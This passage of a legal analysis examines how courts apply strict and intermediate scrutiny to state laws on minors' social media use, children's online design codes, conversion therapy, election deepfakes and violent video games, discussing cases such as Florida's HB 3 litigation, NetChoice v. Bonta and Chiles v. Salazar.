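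NetChoice and the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), another trade group, sued in October 2024. Judge Mark Walker, a federal trial judge in Tallahassee, blocked the law in June 2025, and Fortune (2025) reports that he considered it "likely unconstitutional". He defended minors' own rights, saying that "Youth are people, not mere people-in-waiting or extensions of their parents."

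**The 2025 stay.** In November 2025 a panel of the Eleventh Circuit voted two to one to suspend Walker's order, so that Florida could enforce the law during the appeal. Judge Elizabeth Branch wrote the majority opinion in *Computer & Communications Industry Association v. Uthmeier* (2025). She first found that neither the law's definition of a platform nor its list of addictive features referred to any type of content. She then concluded, CBS News reports, that the challengers had offered no evidence that legislators wanted to suppress particular topics or views. Judge Robin Rosenbaum dissented. Calvert (2026), in *Restricting Minors' Access to Social Media*, saw the split as a sign of "rifts" over the First Amendment.

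The State of Utah (2025), joined by 26 other states and the District of Columbia, filed a brief supporting Florida. Utah's own definition had failed in the trial court.

**The 2026 ruling.** On October 14, 2026, the three judges who decided the appeal itself unanimously set aside Walker's order. Judge Kevin Newsom wrote that HB 3 applies "wholly without regard to the topics discussed" on a platform and that "Truth Social is just as likely as Instagram to be affected by HB3", according to The Straits Times' *Florida can enforce state law barring young kids from social media* (2026). Truth Social is Donald Trump's platform, so Newsom's comparison counters any suspicion that Florida's Republican legislature was targeting its political opponents.

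Florida still had to pass the lighter test that applies to neutral laws. The court accepted the state's interest in "protecting minors from social media addiction", as quoted by the Free Speech Center. The judges called this interest important and did not need to decide whether it was compelling. They also found that the law probably does not burden substantially more speech than necessary, noting that it reaches only platforms that are shown to induce heavy use by children and that combine algorithms with an addictive feature. A site that teenagers visit for ten minutes a day remains open to them even if it has infinite scroll.

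Florida describes its interest narrowly, which might have been risky under strict scrutiny. Intermediate scrutiny only requires the interest to be important, so Florida could describe its aim almost as narrowly as it wrote the statute, with little risk.

The Eleventh and Ninth Circuits' opinions on like counts are hard to reconcile. Florida's HB 3 lists visible like counts as an addictive feature, and Branch found nothing in that list that refers to content. The Ninth Circuit held that California's rule against showing like counts to minors is content-based. California ordered platforms to hide the counts, whereas Florida uses them as one of several features that help determine which platforms the law covers, and a platform with autoplay would qualify without them. Still, a company whose only addictive feature was the like count could avoid HB 3 by removing it, so the law would give that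 company a strong reason to do what California could not order.

The challengers mainly reply that Florida singled out one kind of speaker. CCIA's *Florida's HB3 Violates the First Amendment By Singling Out Social Media Sites* objects that the law "rations" lawful speech, takes decisions away from parents and leaves out services such as Disney+. Newsom's comparison of Truth Social with Instagram doesn't answer this objection because both are social media. A 12-year-old may watch Disney+ for five hours a day but may not open an account on a covered platform to follow a museum. After *TikTok*, however, a state may treat one medium differently because of how it works, and under intermediate scrutiny it may address only part of a problem.

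The point about parents is stronger. Parents cannot waive HB 3's ban for children under 14, even if they have looked at an app and approved of it. This matters to whether the law restricts more speech than necessary. The October ruling settled only the preliminary injunction, and the case now goes back to the trial court in Tallahassee, which can return to the point about parents. NetChoice has said it is considering its options.

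A Florida state court may have to consider the same law. The state sued Snap, which owns Snapchat, in April 2025, alleging that it used addictive features and opened accounts for children aged 13 and younger. A federal trial judge also found the law probably unconstitutional and refused to order Snap to comply. The Eleventh Circuit set that decision aside on the same October day and sent the case to state court, The Straits Times reports.

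### What a state gains from intermediate scrutiny

Under intermediate scrutiny, a state does not have to prove that its interest is compelling or that every milder measure would fail. The results can look odd to a parent. Virginia allows a 15-year-old an hour a day on each app and lets parents change the limit, and a court has blocked its law. Florida bars a 13-year-old from having an account, even with a parent's approval, and is allowed to enforce its ban. Virginia's exemptions for news, sports and entertainment explain only part of the difference, because the Virginia judge expected the one-hour limit to fail intermediate scrutiny too. Another judge might say the same of Florida's ban.

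Deleting the exemptions would solve only part of the problem. Legislators usually add them to keep a law from reaching too far, and without them the hourly limit might apply to a newspaper's comment section or a site for chess players. The law would be more clearly neutral but would burden more speech, which makes intermediate scrutiny harder to pass. Florida avoided this trade-off by narrowing its law according to how much time young users spend on a platform. The threshold of two hours a day is the same whatever users discuss, and a regulator can check it without reading any posts, though only if the platform's figures on its young users are available and accurate.

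## Protecting children as the stated interest

When a state must show a compelling interest in a case about minors, it says that it is protecting children. Judges nearly always accept this. NetChoice conceded the point in Virginia, and in a 2024 case about a California law, the Ninth Circuit simply assumed that the interest was compelling before asking whether the law fit it. But the Supreme Court decisions behind this practice dealt with street work, pornography and sexual abuse, and their reasoning doesn't automatically extend to an app that a teenager finds hard to stop using.

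### What the leading cases protected children from

One evening in December 1941, Sarah Prince, a Jehovah's Witness, took her nine-year-old niece, Betty Simmons, to offer religious magazines with her for five cents on a street corner in Brockton, Massachusetts. The state did not allow girls under 18 or boys under 12 to sell anything in the street, so a court fined Prince for supplying the magazines and letting Betty work. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the convictions in *Prince v. Massachusetts* (1944). The justices agreed that the state could not have applied such a ban to adults, but accepted it for children because of the "crippling effects of child employment" and the dangers of the street, which a guardian's presence may reduce but cannot remove.

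Despite its fame, *Prince* is a limited precedent for speech laws. Sarah Prince conceded that the ban did not violate freedom of the press, and relied instead on religious freedom and her rights as a guardian. The majority also did not ask for evidence that the work had harmed Betty. Justice Frank Murphy, dissenting, would have required proof of a "grave and immediate danger" and found none. The case still establishes that a state has more power over children than over adults and may sometimes use it against a guardian's wishes.

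In *Ginsberg v. New York* (1968), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld a New York law that barred the sale of magazines with pictures of naked women to anyone under 17. The case involved a store owner who had sold such magazines to a 16-year-old boy. The Court reasoned that parents are entitled to laws that help them raise their children, and that the state has its own interest in children's welfare.

New York's legislature had declared that such material was a basic cause of impaired moral development. The Court thought it "very doubtful" that this was accepted science. Researchers had neither demonstrated nor disproved a causal link, and the Court upheld the law because the legislature's belief was not irrational. This low standard of proof applied only because the First Amendment does not protect such sales to minors, so a state that restricts ordinary posts can't rely on it.

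In *New York v. Ferber* (1982), the U.S. Supreme Court called the state's interest in "safeguarding the physical and psychological wellbeing of a minor" compelling, and thought this too obvious to need explaining (the passage is reprinted in the textbook chapter *Unprotected Categories*). A Manhattan bookseller had sold an undercover officer two films depicting the sexual abuse of young boys. The jury acquitted him of promoting obscenity but convicted him under a New York law against distributing a child's sexual performance, which required no proof that the films were obscene. The Court upheld that law. It was mainly concerned with the children in such films rather than children who might watch them.

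The Court applied the same interest to children as an audience in *Sable Communications v. FCC* (1989). Congress had banned indecent commercial telephone messages, known as dial-a-porn, for callers of every age. The Court agreed that shielding minors from the messages was a compelling interest, although adults had a right to hear them. The government lost because it had not shown that credit card checks, access codes or scrambling would fail to keep most children from hearing the messages.

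Judges have several reasons for accepting the interest so readily. Children are less able than adults to judge what they are choosing. In *Ginsberg*, Justice Potter Stewart compared a child to a member of a captive audience, who lacks the "full capacity for individual choice" that free speech presupposes. Parents cannot always be present, and childhood injuries can have lasting effects. Tactics probably matter too, since a company gains little by telling a judge that children's health is unimportant when it can win, as the challenger did in *Sable*, by showing that the law is too broad.

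### Where the interest stops

"Psychological well-being" could cover almost anything that upsets a child, but the Supreme Court has limited its reach by recognizing that minors have speech rights of their own. In *Tinker v. Des Moines* (1969), Iowa schools had suspended students for wearing black armbands to protest the Vietnam War. The Court ruled for the students because the schools had no good reason to expect substantial disruption. One of the students, Mary Beth Tinker, was 13, too young today for an account on the platforms that Florida's HB 3 covers.

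*Erznoznik v. City of Jacksonville* (1975) concerned a Florida city's ordinance that prohibited drive-in theaters from showing nudity on any screen visible from the street, partly to protect children. The Court pointed out that the ordinance would apply even to a baby's buttocks or the naked body of a war victim. It said the government may not suppress speech that is neither obscene for minors nor otherwise unprotected just because legislators think the ideas or images unsuitable for the young. The Court repeated the point in *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association*, where it wrote that a state's authority to protect children does not give it a "free-floating power" over which ideas they encounter.

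A state has to identify an injury beyond exposure to the idea itself. Lost sleep and contact with an adult who intends abuse would qualify, but distress at reading about a war would not. Posts that encourage self-harm are a harder case, because the injury may be grave but comes through the message. A state can try to restrict them, but it should expect strict scrutiny.

### Four interests that statutes combine

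A law that claims to protect children may be pursuing any of four aims, and each calls for different evidence and a different remedy.

| Interest | Evidence that supports it | Remedy that suits it |
|---|---|---|
| Preventing injury | The product causes a specific harm, such as abuse by strangers | A limit on the feature that causes the harm |
| Preventing compulsive use | Children stay longer than they intend, and a particular design keeps them there | Removing or interrupting that design |
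| Supporting parents' authority | Parents try to supervise, and the existing tools fail them | Controls that leave the decision to the parent |
| Protecting privacy | The company takes or shares data that the service does not need | A limit on collecting, keeping or sharing the data |

Evidence for one interest often gives little support to another. A study linking social media to depression, for example, does not show that parents lack control. Usage records can prove that teenagers spend four hours a day on an app, but time alone does not establish harm, since some teenagers spend as long reading novels. The state also has to explain what is wrong with the time spent on the app, for instance that users try to stop and can't.

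Privacy is probably the easiest interest to prove. A child loses privacy when a company takes her data, so the state needs no medical research to show harm. California's Age-Appropriate Design Code, a 2022 law on online services that children use, restricts the collection of a child's precise location and requires services to signal to the child when someone is tracking her. NetChoice challenged much of the law but not those provisions.

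Statutes that combine interests can end up with a remedy that suits only one of them. California's SB 976, for example, requires parental consent for personalized feeds. If these feeds cause compulsive use, a parent's consent doesn't make them less habit-forming. The state also doesn't need to prove compulsion if its aim is to support parents. California could reasonably answer that parents know which children can handle such a feed, but that answer makes parental authority the main justification and compulsive use only a reason for parents to be careful.

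### Relying on parents' authority

Some supporters of age limits would base them on parental authority. In the Institute for Family Studies' *The First Amendment Protects Kids From Big Tech* (2023), Clare Morell argues that requiring a parent's consent for a social media account regulates contracts, not speech. States already require a parent's signature on a child's liability waiver or life insurance contract, and a teenager who accepts a platform's terms gives away rights to her data. Many states also require a parent's consent for tattoos, which are expressive. Morell writes that even the best parental-control software is incomplete, so parents must either cut their children off from parts of school and social life or surrender them to the platforms.

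This approach has a legal advantage because *Ginsberg* treated helping parents as an interest in its own right, one that does not depend on disputed research about mental health. A mother may refuse her son an account because of his grades, her religion or a dislike of Instagram, and the state doesn't have to show that she is right.

The contract argument is less convincing. A newspaper subscription is also a contract, and a law requiring a parent's consent before a 15-year-old could subscribe would burden her right to read.

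Opponents also object that such laws impose the state's choice on parents. In *Brown*, the Supreme Court said that a law forbidding children something until a parent agrees imposes the government's authority, subject only to a parental veto. A footnote in *Ginsberg* quotes the legal scholar Louis Henkin, who distinguished laws that impose a morality on children from laws that support parents in dealing with their children's morals "as they see fit". The New York law in *Ginsberg* was arguably of the second kind, because parents who disagreed with it could buy the magazines for their children.

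The strength of the objection depends on what happens when a parent does nothing. A time limit that parents can switch on carries out their decision, whereas Virginia's one-hour limit carries out the state's decision unless a parent changes it. Parental-consent laws like those in Ohio and Nebraska work similarly, since a child can't have an account until a parent consents. *Prince* suggests that a state may sometimes overrule parents, as Florida's ban does for children under 14, but a state that does so can't claim to be supporting their authority. It has to defend the ban with evidence that it protects children from injury or compulsive use.

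Morell's essay contains the same tension. In 2023 Judge Brooks compared an earlier Arkansas age-check law to checking identification at the door of a mall that contains both bars and bookstores. Morell replies that social media is like the bar, because its design harms children regardless of what they view. But if the product itself is harmful, it is unclear why a parent's consent would be the remedy.

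### When "well-being" becomes the rule

The California legislature passed the Age-Appropriate Design Code unanimously. The law's stated purpose is to protect children's "privacy, safety, and well-being", which is close to the interest the Supreme Court called compelling in *Ferber*. But the New York law in *Ferber* prohibited a specific act, distributing a child's sexual performance, while parts of California's law made well-being itself the standard companies had to meet. The attorney general could seek up to $2,500 per affected child for a negligent violation and $7,500 for an intentional one. NetChoice sued before the law took effect, and a federal trial judge has twice issued an injunction blocking all of it. Each time, the Ninth Circuit left only part of the injunction in place.

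The central issue in the 2024 appeal was a requirement that businesses write a report before offering a new product that children were likely to use. The report had to identify any risk of "material detriment to children" from the company's handling of data, and the company had to plan how to reduce that risk before children used the product. The statute listed eight subjects to consider, including design features that prolong use and the collection of sensitive data, but most involved the risk that children would come across harmful material.

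California argued that the reports were about data management, not content, and that they would stay confidential. Judge Milan Smith, who wrote both Ninth Circuit opinions on the Code, tested this with the state's own example, in which a student researches eating disorders for a school project and the site's profiling then shows her more on the subject. He reasoned that the company cannot assess the risk without deciding which material about eating disorders harms children. The law therefore forced companies to express opinions on a controversial subject. It also made them act as censors for the state, because they had to reduce the risk. Smith applied strict scrutiny for both reasons.

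The requirement failed because California had less restrictive options. It could have encouraged companies to offer filters, taught families to use them and enforced existing criminal laws. Smith also quoted a warning from the American Civil Liberties Union that material likely to distress a minor includes online mental health communities, reports of school shootings and teenagers' own posts about a breakup. The court left open whether a state could require a report limited to features that prolong use or to the collection of sensitive data. California might have had a better chance of keeping its reports if they had covered those subjects without also requiring companies to judge content.

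The second appeal, decided in March 2026, concerned a different constitutional requirement, that laws not be too vague. Under the due process guarantee, a law is invalid if ordinary people cannot tell what it forbids or if it invites arbitrary enforcement, and courts are stricter about this where speech is involved. The Code prohibited companies from using a child's personal information in ways they had reason to know were "materially detrimental" to a child's health or well-being. A similar rule covered dark patterns, which are interfaces that undermine a user's ability to choose. The Code also limited profiling children and collecting or reusing their data, with exceptions for practices in "the best interests of children" if the company could show a compelling reason.

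California defended these terms with clear cases, such as using a child's data to recommend tobacco or to connect the child with an abuser. Smith answered that the hard cases were lost sleep, distraction and hurt feelings, and that the Code gave no guidance on them. Because the rule used the phrase "a child", a company with millions of young users might be liable for harm to any one of them.

The state also argued that judges routinely apply a "best interests" test in custody disputes. But in those cases a judge hears evidence about one child. Under the Code, a company had to decide in advance what would be best for every child who might use its product. The court thought the test could not give fair notice when applied on that scale.

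Limiting California's rule on detrimental uses to companies with "reason to know" of the harm did not resolve its vagueness. New York's law in *Ginsberg* contained the same phrase and survived a vagueness challenge, but there the phrase applied to a magazine's contents and the buyer's age, which a shopkeeper could check. The New York statute also defined nudity by listing parts of the body. A company in California had to know whether a child's well-being would suffer, but the law did not define how much harm counted.

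The Ninth Circuit kept the block on these rules, lifted the rest of the block, and sent the case back to the trial court. Techdirt (2026) welcomed the vagueness ruling and described the rules as an attempt to keep children from content that "might make them sad". That description fits the risk reports better than the data rules, which a company could violate without showing a child any content, for example by giving the child's address to a stranger.

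*Ninth Circuit Deals Another Blow to Big Tech's Campaign for Broad Immunity*, from EPIC, the privacy group where Iorio works, stresses that the court found the terms vague but did not find that the rules burdened companies' speech. It argues that California could delete the vague words and keep the substance. Deletion would be easiest for "best interests", which appears only in exceptions. The rules would then be clearer but also stricter, because a company could no longer rely on the exception to reuse message data to detect adults grooming children. The ban on "materially detrimental" uses would be harder to repair, because it has no content without those words.

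The ruling may matter outside California. Marmor (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Issues Mixed Ruling on California Age-Appropriate Design Code Act*, warns that other states' design codes contain the same terms, which could attract new challenges. EPIC points out that the recent codes in Vermont, Nebraska and South Carolina avoid them. Johnson (2026), in *The Ninth Circuit Provides a Potential Roadmap for Future Child Safety Laws*, is also optimistic, though she filed a brief supporting California's Code.

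The 2024 opinion provides part of that roadmap, as it suggested that a state could define data practices and product designs without referring to harmful content. California could also turn its own examples into rules, such as a ban on using children's data to recommend tobacco, alcohol or gambling. Such rules would be clear, but they would not address lost sleep. To do that, the legislature would have to name the practice that causes it. The obvious candidate is night-time notifications, which courts have tended to treat as protected speech.

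## Adult health and public institutions as the stated interest

A state cannot justify protecting adults by arguing, as it can for children, that they are too young to choose for themselves. Adults may smoke, diet badly and ignore their doctors, and they may listen to people who encourage them to. Judges still treat public health as a weighty aim, but the Supreme Court has rejected several attempts to protect it by limiting what adults could hear or say. The Court has upheld a few narrow speech limits that protect courts and elections.

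### Limits on tobacco advertising and prescription data

States have lost important cases over restricting advertising for health reasons, even though advertising should be one of the easier kinds of speech to restrict. Commercial speech generally receives less protection than other speech, as the Congressional Research Service notes. Under a test from *Central Hudson* (1980), the government may restrict truthful advertising of a lawful product if it has a substantial interest, the restriction directly advances that interest, and the restriction is no more extensive than necessary. The test doesn't require the interest to be compelling.

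In *Lorillard Tobacco Co. v. Reilly* (2001), tobacco companies challenged Massachusetts rules that banned outdoor tobacco advertising within 1,000 feet of a school or playground and required shops in those zones to place indoor tobacco advertisements at least five feet above the floor. The Supreme Court held that federal law barred the state from applying these rules to cigarettes, so it considered the First Amendment only for cigars and smokeless tobacco. It called the interest in preventing underage tobacco use "substantial, and even compelling", and it accepted the state's evidence that advertising affects demand among minors. The Court struck down the outdoor ban because it left companies too few ways to reach adults, who may lawfully buy the products. The companies estimated that the zones covered about 90% of Boston, Worcester and Springfield. The Court also struck down the five-foot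 rule, partly because children can look up and see advertisements above that height.

The Court upheld a different Massachusetts rule, which required shops to keep tobacco where customers had to ask a clerk for it. That rule controlled access to the product, regardless of what anyone said about it. The distinction between access and speech helps a state that regulates cigars more than one that regulates social media, since people use social media by reading and posting speech.

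*Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011) concerned speech between adults, namely drug sales representatives' pitches to doctors. Pharmacies keep records of what each doctor prescribes. Data companies bought these records and sold reports based on them to drug makers, whose sales representatives used the reports to tailor their pitches to individual doctors. Vermont prohibited the sale or use of the records for marketing unless the doctor agreed. It argued that this marketing led doctors to prescribe expensive new drugs when cheaper ones would have been as good or safer.

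The Supreme Court struck down the law by six votes to three. Researchers and people promoting generic drugs could still use the same records, so Vermont had burdened one group of speakers because of their message. Justice Anthony Kennedy agreed that lower costs and better health were proper goals, but he wrote that the "fear that people would make bad decisions if given truthful information" could not justify pursuing them by making salespeople less persuasive. Justice Stephen Breyer dissented, viewing the law as an ordinary economic regulation.

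Kennedy suggested that a privacy law allowing disclosure only in a few well-justified circumstances would have presented a very different case. A state that objects to how companies use personal data to influence adults should therefore restrict the data for nearly everyone. Vermont's mistake was to restrict it only for the companies whose persuasion it disliked.

### Talk therapy in *Chiles v. Salazar*

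The Supreme Court's decision in *Chiles v. Salazar* (2026) gives states less freedom than many had assumed to regulate what licensed health professionals say when treating patients. In 2019 Colorado prohibited licensed counselors from trying to change a minor's sexual orientation or gender identity. A counselor who broke the rule risked a fine, probation or the loss of her license. The state cited evidence associating this practice, known as conversion therapy, with depression, anxiety and suicide attempts. Although the law protected minors, the Court's reasoning also applies to the treatment of adults.

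Kaley Chiles, a counselor who uses only talk therapy, objected to the limits on her conversations with clients who wanted to change, but not to the ban on physical methods such as electric shocks. The lower courts considered those conversations professional conduct and applied rational-basis review. The Supreme Court reversed 8–1. Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote that speech does not become conduct merely because a state calls it a treatment. He also found that Colorado was discriminating by viewpoint, the most suspect kind of content-based regulation, because it let Chiles help a gay client accept his orientation but not try to change it.

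The Court decided that a health aim could not lower the level of review. It did not decide whether Colorado's interest was compelling or weigh the state's medical evidence. Gorsuch pointed out that the American Psychiatric Association listed homosexuality as a disorder in 1952. He argued that under Colorado's theory, a state at that time could have prohibited counselors from affirming gay clients, and judges would probably have upheld the ban.

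Courts still review two kinds of health rules less strictly. A state may require doctors to disclose risks before an operation, because operating without the patient's consent would be an assault. It may also require factual, uncontroversial disclosures in commercial speech. Gorsuch also distinguished malpractice suits, in which a patient must prove that the professional breached a duty and caused an injury, whereas Colorado could punish Chiles for expressing a view.

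The ruling's reach depends largely on a disagreement between two other justices. Justice Elena Kagan, joined by Justice Sonia Sotomayor, agreed with the result but thought that a law restricting the content of medical advice without favoring a viewpoint might not need strict scrutiny. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, the only dissenter, replied that a standard of care always favors the medical profession's current viewpoint about what works. She listed rules she thought were now at risk, including duties to serve a client's best interests and bans on cruel treatment.

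Kagan's distinction works well for some of Jackson's examples. Kansas prohibits counselors from guaranteeing a cure, whether they promise to change a client's orientation or to end his depression. The distinction works less well for "best interests", because a licensing board can't apply that standard without deciding which advice was bad. Bloomberg Law's *Chiles Alters Trajectory for Professional Speech Cases* (2026) predicts that the decision will weaken states' defenses of other laws on medical practice.

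The courts have not settled whether Colorado can pass strict scrutiny. In May 2026 the Tenth Circuit returned the case to the trial court in *Chiles v. Salazar* (2026). Judge Harris Hartz dissented because he thought Colorado had no chance. He asked why, if the need to prevent this therapy is compelling, the statute leaves clergy and other unlicensed people free to offer it. Colorado can reasonably answer that families see a license as a sign that the state vouches for the person holding it. But that answer better supports a rule about honest use of the license than a claim that the therapy itself is intolerably dangerous. Chiles's lawyers at Alliance Defending Freedom (2026) renewed their request for a preliminary injunction in July. Michigan agreed that month not to enforce its own ban, according to WMUK's *MI agrees not to enforce conversion therapy ban* (2026).

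A critic writing for SCOTUSblog asks whether a state could still prohibit therapists from advising patients to kill themselves. A Minnesota case about an ordinary citizen suggests that it could, at least in part. William Melchert-Dinkel, a former nurse, posed online as a suicidal young woman and urged people he met there to end their lives. In 2014 the Minnesota Supreme Court accepted that the state had a compelling interest in preserving life. It struck down the ban on "encouraging" or "advising" suicide as too broad, but upheld the ban on "assisting" it, even when done through words. A state can therefore meet the threshold for adults if the injury is death and the law covers only speech closely connected to it.

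*Chiles* also affects laws about online content. NetChoice reads it as preventing states from relabeling limits on platforms and AI recommendations as rules about business conduct. That reading goes too far for features such as infinite scroll, which express little. It is more convincing for a law that requires platforms to suppress posts praising extreme thinness but not posts about recovery, because such a law favors one viewpoint, even if the medical reasons are sound. A law suppressing all posts about eating disorders would not favor a viewpoint, but it would also hide posts that help people recover.

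### Courts, polling places and campaign money

States have won more often when they were protecting an institution. In 2009 Lanell Williams-Yulee, a candidate for county judge in Florida, mailed voters a letter asking for campaign contributions. Florida allows a judicial candidate's committee to raise money but bars the candidate from asking for it personally, so the state disciplined her. The Supreme Court upheld the rule in *Williams-Yulee v. Florida Bar* (2015). Chief Justice John Roberts applied strict scrutiny and found a compelling interest in public confidence in the integrity of judges. People may reasonably doubt a judge who has asked for money from lawyers who appear before her.

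Roberts admitted that this interest is hard to define or document. He also did not require Florida to address every threat to it, even though the state lets candidates find out who donated and write thank-you notes. Justice Antonin Scalia complained in dissent that the majority was applying only "the appearance of strict scrutiny". His complaint has some merit, since a state that offered so little evidence about an app's effects would probably lose.

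In *Burson v. Freeman* (1992), the Court upheld a Tennessee law against campaigning within 100 feet of the entrance to a polling place. Four of the five justices in the majority applied strict scrutiny, while the fifth, Scalia, thought a lower standard applied. The four relied on the history of voter bribery and intimidation. In the nineteenth century, parties printed their own ballots, often in distinctive colors, so party workers at the polls could see whether the voters they had bribed or threatened were voting as instructed. States responded with the secret ballot and a restricted area around where people voted, which all fifty states had by 1992. Tennessee did not have to prove that 100 feet worked better than 25, a difference that Justice Harry Blackmun noted takes a voter about 15 seconds to walk.

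*Buckley v. Valeo* (1976) is the leading case on money in politics. Congress had limited individual contributions to a federal candidate to $1,000 per election, and also limited how much people could spend independently to support or oppose a candidate. The Court upheld the contribution limit because large contributions can buy favors from officeholders or appear to do so. It reviewed that limit somewhat less strictly than it would a ban on speech. It struck down the spending limits, partly because independent spending is less likely to be part of a corrupt bargain.

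Congress had also hoped to make political influence more equal. The Court held that government may not restrict some people's speech to strengthen the relative voice of others. It relied on that principle in *Moody* when it rejected Texas's attempt to rebalance what platforms show. A state that says recommendation systems give extreme voices too much influence will face the same objection.

In all three cases, the government restricted a specific act close to the institution's work and left almost all political speech alone. Williams-Yulee could say anything about the courts as long as she did not personally ask for money. Minnesota went further and prohibited judicial candidates from announcing their views on disputed legal issues. The state also said it was protecting the impartiality of its judges, but the Court struck down the rule in *Republican Party of Minnesota v. White* (2002).

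### Election deepfakes

California relied on a similar interest when it legislated against deepfakes (realistic but fabricated audio, images or video). Its law AB 2839, signed in September 2024, prohibited the malicious distribution of "materially deceptive" election content for 120 days before an election and, in some cases, 60 days afterward. Recipients could sue for damages. Satirists could avoid liability by labeling their work as manipulated. A spokesman for Governor Gavin Newsom told Fortune (2024) that California's deepfake laws protected democracy.

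Christopher Kohls, who makes political parodies on YouTube as "Mr. Reagan", sued, and the satirical site Babylon Bee later joined him. John Mendez, a federal trial judge in Sacramento, blocked most of the law in October 2024. As JURIST's *Federal court blocks California law regulating deepfakes ahead of election* (2024) reports, he found that it was not narrowly tailored to the state's interest in free and fair elections.

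His final ruling in *Kohls v. Bonta*, in August 2025, followed the same pattern. He accepted election integrity as a compelling interest but held that the law was not the least restrictive way to protect it, according to Bloomberg Law's *California Parody Labels Law Nixed Because They ‘Kill the Joke’* (2025). Daily Journal's *Judge strikes down California deepfake law as unconstitutional* (2025) quotes his finding that the law discriminated by "content, viewpoint, and speaker". It discriminated by viewpoint because it covered fake videos likely to harm a candidate's prospects but not those likely to improve them.

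California's law differs from the one in *Burson* mostly in scope. Tennessee restricted campaigning only near polling places, while California restricted political video everywhere for four months. Tennessee could also point to a century of bribery and intimidation at the polls. California was responding to a new technology, and Mendez declined to relax the usual rules for it, as AEI's *Babylon Bee 1, California 0* explains.

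Other judges could disagree with him. The Supreme Court held in *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), a case about a man who lied about winning a military medal, that a statement does not lose protection merely because it is false. The legal scholar Eugene Volokh told The Washington Times (2024) that protecting lies as fully as true speech would go further than that, and that some courts might treat deepfakes differently. One reason to do so is that a voter who would discount a rumor may believe a recording. But that reason supports a law against convincing fakes better than one that also requires labels on obvious parody.

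The same judge ruled in August 2025 against AB 2655, which required large platforms to take down deepfakes of candidates. According to Legal Newsline, he did not rule on the First Amendment arguments, so the decision adds little on compelling interests. The Los Angeles Times' *Judge blocks California law that targeted deepfake campaign ads* (2024) reported that a narrower California law remained in force after the first ruling on AB 2839. That law requires candidates and political committees to disclose their use of AI in advertisements.

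California could also have limited AB 2839 to fakes that give voters a false election date or polling place. The Supreme Court said in *Minnesota Voters Alliance v. Mansky* (2018) that it did not doubt a state's power to prohibit messages intended to mislead voters about voting requirements and procedures. Such a law would protect the act of voting, as Tennessee's law did, without restricting parodies of politicians.

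### AI as a threat to institutions

Some scholars think AI threatens institutions much more broadly. The law professors Hartzog and Silbey (2025) argue in *How AI Destroys Institutions* that AI systems erode expertise, cut short decision-making and isolate people. Courts, universities and the press depend on people who learn from colleagues, explain their decisions and take responsibility for them. Hartzog and Silbey therefore call current AI systems "a death sentence for civic institutions". Hendrix (2026) reports in *Considering How AI Destroys Democratic Institutions* that, in their view, the danger does not necessarily come from misuse.

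A reviewer for Jotwell notes that Hartzog and Silbey's article never mentions the Constitution. A state could not simply adopt its thesis as a compelling interest. The speech limits that survived in *Burson* and *Williams-Yulee* each addressed one identifiable threat to one function, whereas Hartzog and Silbey describe a gradual decline with many causes across several institutions.

However, a state can address much of this concern without restricting anyone's speech. If judges lose expertise because software drafts their opinions, the court system can limit its own use of the software. The press is the hardest case because a law limiting newspapers' reliance on AI would interfere with editorial decisions, which the Supreme Court protected in *Miami Herald v. Tornillo*.

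### A threshold for legislators

Legislators could adopt a threshold similar to the compelling interest test for all technology products, even where a law would not restrict speech. They would then impose binding limits only on products that harm people's health or well-being or prevent a core institution from doing its work. They would leave other complaints to public criticism, consumer choice and voluntary standards.

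The proposed threshold would exclude taste and moral disapproval, which constitutional law excludes only in part. The Supreme Court wrote in *Brown* that "disgust is not a valid basis for restricting expression". But under rational-basis review, some judges accept morality as reason enough for a law. In 2007 the Eleventh Circuit upheld Alabama's ban on selling sex toys on public morality grounds. A year later another federal appeals court struck down a similar Texas law. Under the proposed threshold, neither state could have passed its ban without evidence that the products hurt someone.

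Companies would also have better notice of what they may sell. A developer can test whether a product disturbs sleep or encourages self-harm and change the design before release, but it can't test whether a future legislature will find the product degrading.

Much of that advantage disappears if "well-being" can mean anything. The Ninth Circuit found the term too vague in California's design code, and *Chiles* shows how both sides of a dispute can claim to promote it. Colorado said it was protecting young clients from harmful therapy, while Chiles said she was helping them reach their own goals. Relying on health alone would exclude loss of privacy and financial loss, which are good reasons to regulate a product even if nobody becomes ill. Naming those injuries would be clearer than hoping that "well-being" includes them.

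A threshold based on harm may also delay a limit until people have been hurt. For example, Colorado effectively prohibited the plaintiffs in a religious freedom case from offering a treatment intended to reverse the effects of abortion pills. The U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado (2025) applied strict scrutiny and ruled against the state because nobody had been injured, although it considered the treatment's effectiveness debatable.

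Courts sometimes allow a government to act before harm occurs. The justices in *Burson* did not make Tennessee abandon its restricted area and wait for intimidation to return, and in *TikTok v. Garland* the Court accepted a prediction that data would be misused. Those governments could point to a long history or a foreign adversary. A state regulating a new app can point to neither, so if it wants to act early, it would do better to begin with measures that don't restrict speech, such as safety testing or limits on data collection.

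Officials may also claim to protect an institution when they want to silence its critics. Virginia did something close to this in *NAACP v. Button*, where it defended its limits on civil rights lawyers as a way to uphold professional standards. It tried again in *Landmark Communications v. Virginia* (1978), where it had prosecuted a newspaper's owner for an accurate report on a confidential inquiry into a judge's conduct. The prosecution was meant partly to protect the reputation of the state's judges and confidence in its courts. The Supreme Court reversed the conviction and held that protecting an official's reputation is not a sufficient reason to punish truthful speech.

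*Williams-Yulee* makes this objection harder to dismiss, because the Court accepted public confidence as a compelling interest there. But the Florida rule in that case restricted how judicial candidates raise money, not what citizens say about them. California's AB 2839 came closer to the danger, because one provision covered fake videos of election officials that were likely to "falsely undermine confidence" in an election's outcome, and it applied to satirists as well as to people trying to deceive. A threshold based on an institution's work, such as counting votes or deciding cases, gives officials less room for abuse than one based on public confidence.

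## Proving that the product causes the harm

How much proof a state needs depends on the level of review. New York won *Ginsberg* without proving that magazines with nude pictures harmed teenagers. Thirty-seven years later, California had far more research when it tried to keep violent video games from minors, but it lost. Selling those games to minors is protected speech, so the state had to pass strict scrutiny.

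### California's law on violent video games

A 2005 California law banned the sale or rental of violent video games to minors and required an "18" label on the package, with fines of up to $1,000 per violation. It covered games in which a player could kill, maim, dismember or sexually assault an image of a human being. The game also had to appeal to a "deviant or morbid interest" of minors, violate community standards for what is suitable for them, and lack serious value for them. The game and software industries sued, and the lower courts blocked the law. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the lower courts' rulings by seven votes to two in *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011).

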